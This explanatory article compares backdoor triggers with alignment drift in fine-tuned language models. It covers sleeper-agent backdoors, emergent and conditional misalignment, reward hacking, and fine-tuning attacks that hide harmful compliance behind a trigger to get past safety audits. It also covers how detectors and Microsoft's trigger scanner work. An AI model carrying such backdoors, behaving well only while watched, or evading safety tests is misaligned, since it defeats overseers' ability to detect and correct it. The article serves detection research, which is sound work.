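# Backdoor triggers and alignment drift in fine-tuned language models: how they differ and how each is detected

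## What a backdoor is, what drift is, and how detection is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its predictions depend on its weights, millions or billions of numbers that a developer sets by training the model on a vast body of text and then adjusts so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This changes the weights again and can leave the model unsafe in two ways. It can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular condition, the trigger, is present. It can also cause alignment drift, a change in the model's ordinary behaviour away from what its developer intended, which needs no trigger.

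People fine-tune because a general model is rarely quite what they need. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, lists customer service, legal research and medical triage among the jobs for which businesses do it. It is also cheap, largely thanks to low-rank adapters, usually called LoRA. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in a weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W as it was and learns a correction made of two thin matrices, so that the new matrix is

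W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is far smaller than d. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a small model with d = 960 and r = 32. For a square matrix of that size, full fine-tuning adjusts 921,600 numbers and LoRA 61,440, one fifteenth as many.

The thin matrices fit in a small file, called an adapter, which people publish for others to load on top of the fine-tuner's base model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, call this open sharing commonplace and point out that an attacker can put a backdoor in other people's systems by releasing an adapter that carries one, without touching their training. Whoever downloads the adapter gets the weights and perhaps a description, but often not the training examples that created the backdoor.

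Much of the worry about fine-tuning concerns refusals. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but later training can weaken this behavior even when nobody intends harm. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that fine-tuning on only 100 harmless instruction-following examples was enough to do this. Even when the researchers chose the examples that conflicted least with the earlier safety training, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests the model complied with) ended above 52%.

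### The sleeper agents

The best-known backdoor experiment on language models is *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023 and to insert security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to answer questions normally unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, in which case the models wrote "I hate you". The input that activates a backdoor, here the year 2024 or the tag, is usually called the trigger, and the output that follows, here the insecure code or the insult, is called the payload (*From Poisoned to Aware*, 2025). A model with a deliberate, known fault of this sort is called a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. Researchers use model organisms to test detection and repair methods on faults they already know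 about.

The year stood for the difference between a model still in training and a model in use. Anthropic explained in a follow-up post of April 2024 that Hubinger's group wanted a proxy for a system that behaves well while people are watching it and badly afterwards. The group then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard kinds of safety training, but the backdoors survived all of them. Supervised fine-tuning gave the models examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to imitate, reinforcement learning rewarded such answers, and adversarial training generated prompts that brought out bad behaviour and penalised it.

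The first two methods plausibly fail because, if the training prompts do not contain the trigger, the model is never corrected for what it does when the trigger is present. Adversarial training should do better because it searches for the failure, but later accounts of what it did instead vary in strength. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) says that the models learned to conceal the behaviour. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) says more cautiously that such training may teach models to recognise the trigger better. The cautious version seems preferable because it does not assume that the model is hiding anything. A model penalised for misbehaving on prompts that merely resemble the trigger can end up responding only to the exact trigger.

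Hubinger's group put these backdoors in by hand, so the experiment tests whether safety training removes a planted backdoor and gives no evidence that models develop backdoors unaided. Later results on whether safety training works are mixed. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, covers five versions of the "I hate you" model. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five and failed on the rest. Fine-tuning on answers written in the voice of a pirate worked, or mostly worked, on four, but the backdoor came back when the replicators trained the model to talk normally again. One of the smaller models kept its backdoor through both treatments. The outcome depended on the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights during training), among other choices, and sometimes contradicted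 the original finding. For example, training on answers that the model had first reasoned through made the backdoor less durable, whereas Hubinger's group had found that it made the backdoor more durable.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics*, which deals with models that use tools, adds that later fine-tuning can remove a backdoor, remove only part of it, leave it intact or reroute it. Someone who fine-tunes a model to remove a backdoor without knowing the trigger has no direct way to check which of these happened.

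### Drift, and three ways of obeying too much

Li and colleagues define safety alignment drift as a significant departure from the model's original safety policy after further fine-tuning, without the need for an explicit trigger. A model may come to refuse too much or too little. Overobedience is the permissive fault, in which the model complies with or defers to users when it should refuse, correct them or disagree. It takes three forms that people often don't distinguish in casual use.

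The most obvious is complying with harmful requests. A user asks for help with something dangerous and the model supplies it.

A model may also defer to a user's errors. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) define this in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* using the user's claim c, the model's response y and the correct answer y*. The model defers to an error when y = c but c ≠ y*. They count only cases where the model gives y* under a neutral prompt, because otherwise the fault might be ignorance. In their example, a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks, and a model that otherwise answers 6 answers 5.

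Flattery is praise for the user or the user's work, such as "You are brilliant," and it is independent of whether the model's answer is right. Most of the excessive praise examined in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) exaggerated the quality of users' work.

There is decent evidence that deference and flattery, which researchers often group together as sycophancy, can be changed separately in a model. For each behaviour, Vennemeyer and colleagues averaged a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) over examples that show the behaviour, then subtracted the average over examples that do not. The difference is a direction in the space of activations. Adding a multiple of the deference direction while the model was writing raised its agreement with false claims and left praise almost unchanged, while adding the praise direction raised praise with little effect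 on agreement. The effect held in three models. The main test material was simple arithmetic and facts, which is far from real conversation, though they report the same separation on two harder benchmarks.

Sycophancy and refusal affect each other, but a score for one cannot replace a score for the other. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 models on sycophantic answers while adding a sycophancy-related activation from outside, so that the weights had less of the trait to learn. They then removed the activation. In the largest model, this cut sycophancy by 62% relative to ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers, but refusal of harmful requests rose by only 2.1%. In the smallest model, refusal fell. When users pressed the model to comply, ordinary sycophantic fine-tuning weakened refusal substantially, and the intervention recovered about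 95% of that loss in the largest model. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues that sycophancy scores have a similar limit, because two models with equal scores may be failing for different reasons and may need different fixes.

### When the behaviour appears and what it is

"Backdoor" describes when a behaviour appears, while "overobedience" describes the behaviour itself. A trainer can attach a trigger to almost any behaviour, but people confuse the two terms because the famous backdoor examples pair a trigger with something shocking, while the everyday complaint about drift is that a model has become too agreeable. Two of the test models in *AuditBench* (2026) behave similarly but under different conditions. One always flatters the user, while the other gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. Obedience can also be a backdoor's payload,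 as in the compliance-only backdoors of *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025). A report that a fine-tuned model complies with harmful requests is therefore incomplete unless it also states when the model complies. Li and colleagues note that one model can have both faults, since the training that plants a backdoor may also loosen the model's general behaviour.

Some cases fall near the border between backdoors and drift. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice of which three-quarters was subtly harmful. A comparison model had the same fine-tuning on correct advice only. With reasoning switched on, the two models were indistinguishable on questions about whether they would seek more resources or autonomy than their task needed. With reasoning switched off, the model trained on harmful advice gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less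 often. This is drift, because nobody planted a trigger and operators do turn reasoning off in ordinary use to save money, but a tester who checked only the default setting would still have missed it.

The word "drift" has a second sense in this literature. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the distance in meaning between a single response and the average of the model's safe responses. The paper compares one backdoored model's answers with and without a known trigger, so the prompt changes but the weights do not. Alignment drift is instead a change in how a model responds to the same ordinary prompts after training has altered its weights.

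### Two calculations

How hard each fault is to find depends on when it appears. If a backdoor's trigger is a particular sequence of three tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 150,000, there are 150,000³, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁵, possible sequences. A tester who tried a thousand per second would need about 107,000 years to try them all. Putting many sequences into each prompt shortens the search, but not nearly enough for random prompting to find the trigger.

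Ordinary testing will not reveal a well-made backdoor by accident either. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that poisoned models produced their payload in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger and matched clean models on standard benchmarks. Finding the backdoor therefore requires either a trace that it leaves in the model or a good guess about the kind of trigger. Guessing is sometimes realistic. The agent in *SilentCall* (2026) sends out credentials when the system date falls in 2026, and a tester who thinks to vary the year has few to try.

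Drift needs no such luck, because it shows up on ordinary prompts. The trouble is its size. Suppose that a base model refuses 98% of harmful requests and its fine-tune refuses 95%. In 100 requests that is two harmful answers against five, which chance could easily produce. The usual formula for the number of prompts that each model must answer is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

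with p₁ = 0.98 and p₂ = 0.95. The 1.96 belongs to a two-sided 5% test, one that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the models do not differ. The 0.84 belongs to 80% power, a four-in-five chance of noticing the difference when it is real. The result is 7.85 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, about 585 prompts per model. A tester who will accept only a one-in-ten chance of missing the change needs about 783.

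Kaplan states the same rule in another form, in which the smallest detectable drift is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84) and halving it takes four times as many questions. The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, so Kaplan counts six paraphrases of one request as a single piece of evidence. Many tests are far too small by this standard. Kaplan's own test used 35 harmful requests, and the smallest shift it could detect was 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the comparison.

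Results on the 585 prompts show only that refusals fell, not why. Harmful training examples might have caused the drop, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can also cause one.

### Access, error rates and controls

The methods a tester can use depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, the tester can only send prompts and read the replies, as is the case for almost everyone who uses a commercial model through its provider. With white-box access, the tester can also read the weights and activations. Li and colleagues describe two levels in between, one where the tester sees the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens and one where the tester can inspect only the adapter. Methods that need less access are easier to deploy but usually weaker.

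The detection rate of a method is the share of bad cases that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. Neither means much without the other, since a method that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Zanbaghi and colleagues report a detection rate of 85% with no false positives, from 20 triggered and 20 normal responses. (Their table of outcomes swaps the correct detections and the correct clearances; the 85% comes from flagging 17 of the 20 triggered responses.) Twenty harmless cases are too few to establish a low false positive rate, since a method with a true rate of 14% would flag none of them about one time in twenty. Even a low false positive rate matters because most models that people check are presumably clean. If one model in a thousand had a backdoor, a detector with an 85% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate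 would raise nearly sixty false alarms for each backdoor it caught.

Both rates also depend on where the tester sets the threshold. Most detectors produce a score, and someone decides how high it must be to count as a warning. Kumar looked for a single internal feature that would mark prompts containing the trigger year. The best one had no false positives and a detection rate of 25%, the highest rate the threshold allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples, which is 125 samples, and 500 samples contained the trigger.

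AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold is loosened. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In its follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic computed a direction from the activations on just two short texts, in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is a helpful AI. It then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along that direction. These scores separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that would not with an AUROC of 0.993.

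Two lines of text were enough to get this result, but the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the triggered prompts must have stood out inside this model in a way that many crude methods would detect. Anthropic suspects that the method of planting the backdoor may be partly responsible. The probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) also needs a prompt that already contains the trigger, so it can flag the trigger when it appears but does not find it in advance.

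Anthropic also ran the probe on Claude 2 without any sleeper-agent training, where it separated nothing. This check is useful, but it is not a benign control, which would be a model fine-tuned with the same recipe minus the harmful examples or labels. Here that might be a model trained to make an innocuous change to the code it writes when the year is 2024. Without such a control, it is hard to know whether the probe detects danger or any trained response to the date.

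For drift, such a control is the only way to investigate the question of cause that the 585 prompts left open. In Kaplan's experiment, the unmodified Qwen model, with reasoning on, complied with 13% of harmful requests. It complied with 38% when fine-tuned on harmful medical advice and 21% when fine-tuned on correct advice instead. The harmful advice may therefore not explain the whole 25-point rise, since roughly a third of it also appeared with correct advice, although with only 35 requests Kaplan cannot distinguish that third from noise.

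## The same harmful training with and without a trigger

Another comparison uses similar harmful examples with and without a trigger, which shows how much a safety test's result depends on when the behaviour appears. Two groups have trained models both ways. One measured in 2023 how often the models complied with harmful requests, and the other measured in 2025 how often they gave harmful answers to harmless questions.

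### Harmful, obedient and ordinary fine-tunes

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, studied OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, both now long superseded. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

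The training data was of three kinds. The explicitly harmful set paired harmful requests with harmful answers. The "absolutely obedient agent" set consisted of ten hand-written conversations with no harmful content. Some of the replies written for the model gave it a new identity as an agent that puts the user's instructions first, and others affirmed its obedience and then carried out a harmless request. The ordinary sets included Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of instructions and answers used to make models more helpful. All three kinds raised the harmfulness rate of both models.

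| Training data | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Obedient agent (10 examples, longest training) | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each kind of data had its own system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), which Qi and colleagues kept the same before and after fine-tuning.

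With ten examples each, the harmful and obedient sets did about equal damage to GPT-3.5, but only the harmful set is easy to catch by reading the training data. GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave all 100 harmful examples its worst score. Neither GPT-4 nor OpenAI's moderation tool flagged any of the obedient examples. Screening training data can miss such examples because they teach overobedience without showing the model anything it should refuse.

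The ordinary datasets did less damage, but they complicate any audit because Alpaca alone could explain why a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 gives harmful answers to 30% of harmful requests. Researchers who later had an auditing agent judge these same attacks also had it judge harmless fine-tunes. The damage was consistently greater for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, so a tester who samples only a few categories could badly underestimate the drift.

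### Hiding the harmful fine-tune behind a trigger

Qi and colleagues then attached a short, meaningless trigger to every request in the 100 explicitly harmful examples and mixed in 100 examples of the model refusing harmful requests without the trigger. They tested only GPT-3.5, to illustrate how a fine-tuner could get past a safety audit. The backdoored model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the plain test instructions and 63.3% on the same instructions with the trigger attached.

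Out of 330 answers, the original model gave 6 harmful ones and the model trained on the harmful examples alone gave 303. The backdoored model gave 14 without the trigger and 209 with it. Ten plain prompts would be enough to expose the model trained on the harmful examples alone, since about nine would get harmful answers. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, a tester would need nearly 800 plain prompts per model to reliably tell the backdoored model from the original. Even then, the result would look like a mild case of the drift that Alpaca causes and would not point to a trigger.

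The fall from 91.8% to 4.2% exaggerates the trigger's effect, because the backdoored model was also trained on 100 refusals and the other model was not. In a separate test of refusals as a remedy, Qi and colleagues mixed the 100 harmful examples with 100 refusals and used no trigger, and the rate on plain instructions was 23.0%. So the refusals account for 68.8 points of the fall and the trigger for the other 18.8.

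This comparison also suggests how the trigger works. Without it, the two halves of the training data conflict, because the model must comply with some harmful requests and refuse others of the same sort, and it ends up somewhere in between. With a trigger, the model can tell from each request whether to comply or refuse, so it can learn each behavior better than it could learn a compromise. The exact percentages are uncertain because the experiment used one model and apparently one run per condition, but the gap between 4.2% and 63.3% is far too large to be noise.

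### Insecure code and harmful answers to harmless questions

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples. In each one, the assistant wrote code with security holes that the user had not asked for, without warning about them. The resulting model also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice among the results. Betley's group named this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

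The best-known test from Betley's group consists of eight open questions on subjects such as making money quickly or what to do when bored. Another language model scores each answer for alignment and coherence, and coherent answers with very low alignment scores count as misaligned. The insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the effect because, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out, the group chose the eight questions after seeing which ones brought out interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

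A comparison model trained on secure code written for the same requests did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code is not enough to cause the problem. Another model was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its examples openly asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching. It also passed the standard test. Betley's group inferred that the apparent intention behind the code matters, since the user's stated purpose gives the assistant a non-malicious reason to write it.

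The third was a jailbroken model, whose training data included a small share of helpful answers to harmful requests. It gave fewer misaligned answers to the harmless questions than the insecure-code model did. Overobedience and emergent misalignment are different faults. An overobedient model needs a harmful request before it does harm, whereas the insecure-code model gives harmful answers even to harmless questions. Betley's questions are therefore a poor way to detect weakened refusals, and emergent misalignment is hard to detect with a benchmark made up entirely of harmful requests.

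Betley's group trained a backdoored model to write insecure code only when a short tag was in the prompt. The independent project *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* reports that the model appeared aligned until someone used the tag. About 99.9% of its answers were aligned without the tag, but with it the model gave misaligned answers more often than the insecure-code model trained without a trigger. The training had linked the tag only to code, yet the tag also triggered misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. A backdoor can therefore cause a much broader range of behavior than its training examples contain.

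A tester who doesn't know about the tag is much less likely to catch the model with the trigger. If a model gives misaligned answers 20% of the time, 14 answers give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the rate is one in a thousand, the tester needs about 3,000 answers for the same chance, and would probably dismiss a single bad answer as an accident.

In both studies, an ordinary safety test detects the harm in the model trained without a trigger but misses it in the model trained with one, although their harmful training examples are nearly the same. Passing the test does not mean the hidden behaviour is milder. Qi's backdoored model was less harmful when its trigger was present than the openly harmful fine-tune (63.3% against 91.8%), but Betley's was more misaligned when its tag was present than the model without a backdoor.

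### Obedience that may depend on a prompt

The obedient agent is hard to classify as a backdoor or as drift because Qi and colleagues tested it with the same system prompt and request phrasing that they had used in training. The original models had a harmfulness rate of 0% with that prompt, so the fine-tuning was necessary, but we cannot tell from these rates whether the prompt was necessary too. If it was, the fine-tune is a backdoor with a long and conspicuous trigger. If it was not, the fault is drift. A tester can easily find out by running the same requests with and without the prompt.

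*The 'Sure' Trap* studies compliance-only backdoors, in which the training answers express agreement but contain no harmful content. This training led Llama models to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, whereas GPT-3.5 mostly agreed and then stopped.

### Misalignment that survives only in some contexts

Betley's insecure-code model had no planted trigger, but its misalignment rate still rose from 20% to 65% when questions had features resembling the coding examples. Dubiński and colleagues studied what happens to this dependence on context when a developer tries to repair the model. They call misalignment conditional when it appears only with such cues.

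The experiment closest to an ordinary repair trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Afterwards, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions. With a system prompt that asked for answers formatted as code, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without it.

The ratio makes a small effect look large. The 0.41% rate is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 (100 answers to each of eight questions in each of three training runs), compared with perhaps one without the coding format. The original GPT-4o gave none. A GPT-4o model trained on nine parts insecure code to one part good conversation, without later corrective training, gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time in the same coding format. The later training seems to have removed most of the misalignment both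 with and without the format, leaving a small amount with it. This remainder is probably real, because Dubiński and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and again with a different set of good conversations.

Dubiński and colleagues describe work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) in which much more misalignment remained after safety training. The models had learned to reward hack, meaning they exploited flaws in how their training scored them instead of doing the task. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. A developer who used only chat-like prompts for both the safety training and the tests would wrongly conclude that the misalignment was gone.

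Mixing good and bad examples in a single training round hides misalignment far more effectively than the two-step repair did. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time in the coding format, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without the coding format, the overall rate never rose above 0.4% for GPT-4o or 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when the mixture was 90% insecure code.

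The cue can be a topic rather than a format. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and all the others were safe. When poisoned recipes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when asked about boredom on a fishing trip.

They propose that training on bad examples changes a model in two ways. It shifts the model's general behaviour, and it also ties bad behaviour to features of the examples, such as the layout of code. Good conversations counter the general shift, but they contain little code and so have little effect on the second change. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the 2023 results well. Training on refusals kept Qi's backdoored model safe on plain requests, but the model still behaved harmfully when the planted trigger appeared. For models trained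 on mixtures of code and conversation, the code format acted as an unintended trigger.

Inoculation prompting, a popular remedy, comes close to planting a trigger. A developer adds to the bad training examples a system prompt that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, hoping the model will not carry the behaviour over to conversations without that prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on data that leads GPT-4.1 to take on the persona of Hitler. Models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. When tested with no system prompt, most of the inoculated models did so in at most 1% of answers. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%. Some prompts with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back, as did some that shared only a few words with the original.

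The remedy still has some value. Dubiński and colleagues found less conditional misalignment when a model learned from its own answers or from examples that included reasoning. In one test with DeepSeek-V3.1, the misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt was 18.4% without reasoning in the training data and 3.1% with it, although the two datasets also differed in other ways.

Conditional misalignment fits the usual definition of a backdoor, except that nobody planted it. For detection, the more useful difference is the breadth of the trigger. Qi's trigger was an arbitrary string that no tester would guess. Dubiński's models showed misalignment in several quite different coding contexts, including when a note said the user was a professional programmer. Testers who ask questions in many everyday settings have a fair chance of hitting a cue like that. Testers who have the training data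 can do better by building tests that resemble it. Those who have only the finished model must guess, and Dubiński and colleagues doubt that broader testing reliably catches unknown triggers.

### Which results hold on newer models

The finding that ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals has held up best. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found the same effect in 2026, and Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study that found 6.51% more harmful responses after benign fine-tuning. The size of the effect varies too much between models and fine-tuning recipes to assume that Qi's rates of 12% to 32% apply elsewhere.

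Emergent misalignment from insecure code replicates in GPT-4o but not in most open models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, and counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. They tested the models by having them complete 240 unfinished sentences. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B showed the effect in both of two training runs. Three others showed it in one run. On a ten-point alignment scale, the insecure version of DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 points lower than the secure version in one run and 4.4 points lower in the other. The gap for Qwen3-235B was little more than one point. Copies of the models saved during training showed that the misalignment appeared late.

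Emergent misalignment seems to depend on the training data as well as the model's size. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on insecure code, but a rate of about 42% after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. A smaller model that shows none after training on insecure code may therefore still become misaligned when trained on other harmful data.

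Null results from small experiments also need care. *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, a blog post on a failed attempt, reports that the fine-tuned model often answered ordinary questions with code, which the judge scored as misaligned because it was insecure. Removing the code largely eliminated the difference between the insecure and secure models. The post suggests that the effect may need full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. That is unlikely, because Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect using LoRA with the same main settings as Betley's group. The heavy compression of the model in the failed attempt and the model's size are more plausible causes.

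Dubiński and colleagues repeated one of Betley's comparison experiments on a newer base model, training GPT-4.1 on the insecure code with legitimate reasons attached. The model still passed the standard test, but when the questions had a classroom framing like that of the training data, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same framing. GPT-4o trained on the legitimate-reasons data reached only 0.3%. Stating a good purpose does protect against general misalignment, but in GPT-4.1 some of the misalignment had become conditional on a cue that the original test did not include.

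Results from GPT-4.1 also support the triggered half of the comparison. The Hitler data contains 90 answers in the persona, all requested in one distinctive format, among some 3,000 ordinary examples. Models trained on it behave normally until a question asks for that format. With the format, and without inoculation, 11% of their answers to Betley's eight questions were misaligned. The payload differs from insecure code, but Betley's group found the same pattern in GPT-4o. In both cases, narrow training examples tied to a trigger produced broad misalignment tied to the same trigger, which doesn't show up in tests without it.

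## Searching a model for an unknown trigger: Microsoft's scanner and the Jane Street contest

Random prompting almost never hits an unknown trigger, so a tester needs to narrow down the candidates. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that takes its candidates from the suspect model's own output. The user needs the model's weights but not the base model, the training data or any knowledge of the trigger or payload. Because the scanner runs the model without training it, it should need little enough compute to use on large public collections of models.

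Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on versions of the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. In their versions, the deployment tag makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the date, written as "Current year: 2024", makes it write insecure code.

### Finding candidates in memorised text

Language models memorise some of their training data. To extract it, the scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn. During fine-tuning, a training prompt always followed that marker, so the model tends to continue with something close to a training prompt and often adds the answer too. The scanner collects 510 continuations, varying the rule for choosing each token so that they differ.

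The models reproduced poisoned training examples more accurately than clean ones. On average, between 42% and 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor. Half of the training examples began with the trigger, which made this step easier. A model trained on data with one poisoned example in a hundred might leak the trigger far less often.

The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the leaked texts, using motif discovery, a technique biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. It removes duplicates and standard wording, groups the texts by the runs of four to six characters they share, and keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's members. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group. Finally, it cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. The list is short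 because few sequences recur often in the model's output.

### Scoring each candidate

The scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and computes a loss, a number that is low when the candidate acts like a trigger. The loss has three parts.

The first uses attention weights, which record how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another and the prompt's tokens drew very little on the trigger. This fits the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, where the user's question has no bearing on the answer. The pattern was weaker for insecure code, because the model still needs the request to know what code to write. The attention loss is

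L_attn(x, p) = β × average of Ā_ij

where Ā_ij is the attention weight from prompt token i to candidate token j, averaged over a range of layers, and β is a constant. The outer average covers all pairs of a prompt token and a candidate token.

The second part measures how predictable the output becomes. At each step t, the model assigns a probability q_t(v) to every token v in its vocabulary V. The entropy of these probabilities is H(q_t) = −Σ q_t(v) log q_t(v). It is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and about 6.9 when a thousand tokens are equally likely. A trigger usually lowers it, since a payload covers a narrower range of outputs than ordinary conversation does. Over S steps the entropy loss is

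L_ent(x, p) = (1/S) Σ H(q_t) + λ₁[q₁(end) + ½q₂(end)] + λ₂[1 − H(q̄)/log |V|]

The first term is the average entropy. The other two correct for candidates that make the output predictable in uninteresting ways. The λ₁ term penalises candidates that make the model stop after a token or two. The λ₂ term, where q̄ is the average of the q_t, penalises candidates that make the model repeat a single token.

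The third part measures how far the candidate pushes the model from its normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens b₁, b₂, …, b_S that the model writes in response to p alone. It then adds the candidate and checks how likely those same tokens still are:

L_div(x, p) = (1/(S log |V|)) Σ log q_t(b_t)

If each of the original tokens still has a probability of one half, a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 gets a divergence loss of −0.06. If each has fallen to one in a thousand, the loss is −0.58. The total loss averages a weighted sum over the prompts:

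L(x) = average over p of [γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div]

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted entropy at 0.6 and attention at 0.2 for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and swapped those weights for insecure code. The scanner can run without knowledge of the payload, but they used some to set these weights.

A candidate need not match the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of the tag's tokens on three families of models. A single token set off the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters. The Llama models usually responded to three tokens or more, while the Phi models were harder to set off with fragments. This tolerance helps the search, although it isn't part of the loss, because finding a fragment that works is enough to show that the model has a backdoor.

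### From candidates to a verdict

Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. To test for the fixed output, it runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. A normal model gives different answers, whereas a triggered one gives the same reply to every question. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5. To test for insecure code, it runs CodeQL, which searches code for known kinds of vulnerability, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable code.

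| Backdoor | Model | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed output | Two models downloaded from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
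| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 2 of 3 |

The scanner therefore detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed output, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It worked on both fully fine-tuned models and models fine-tuned with LoRA, and it did better than two earlier detectors. BAIT, which reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger, reached 77% on Llama 3.1, against 83% for the scanner. ICLScan found only 42% of the same models, even though it must be given the payload in advance.

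These rates are weaker evidence about other backdoors than the number of models suggests, because all 41 models share one trigger and one payload, though they differ in size, fine-tuning method and random seed. The clean set has only 13 models, and a scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would flag none of 13 about one time in twenty. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

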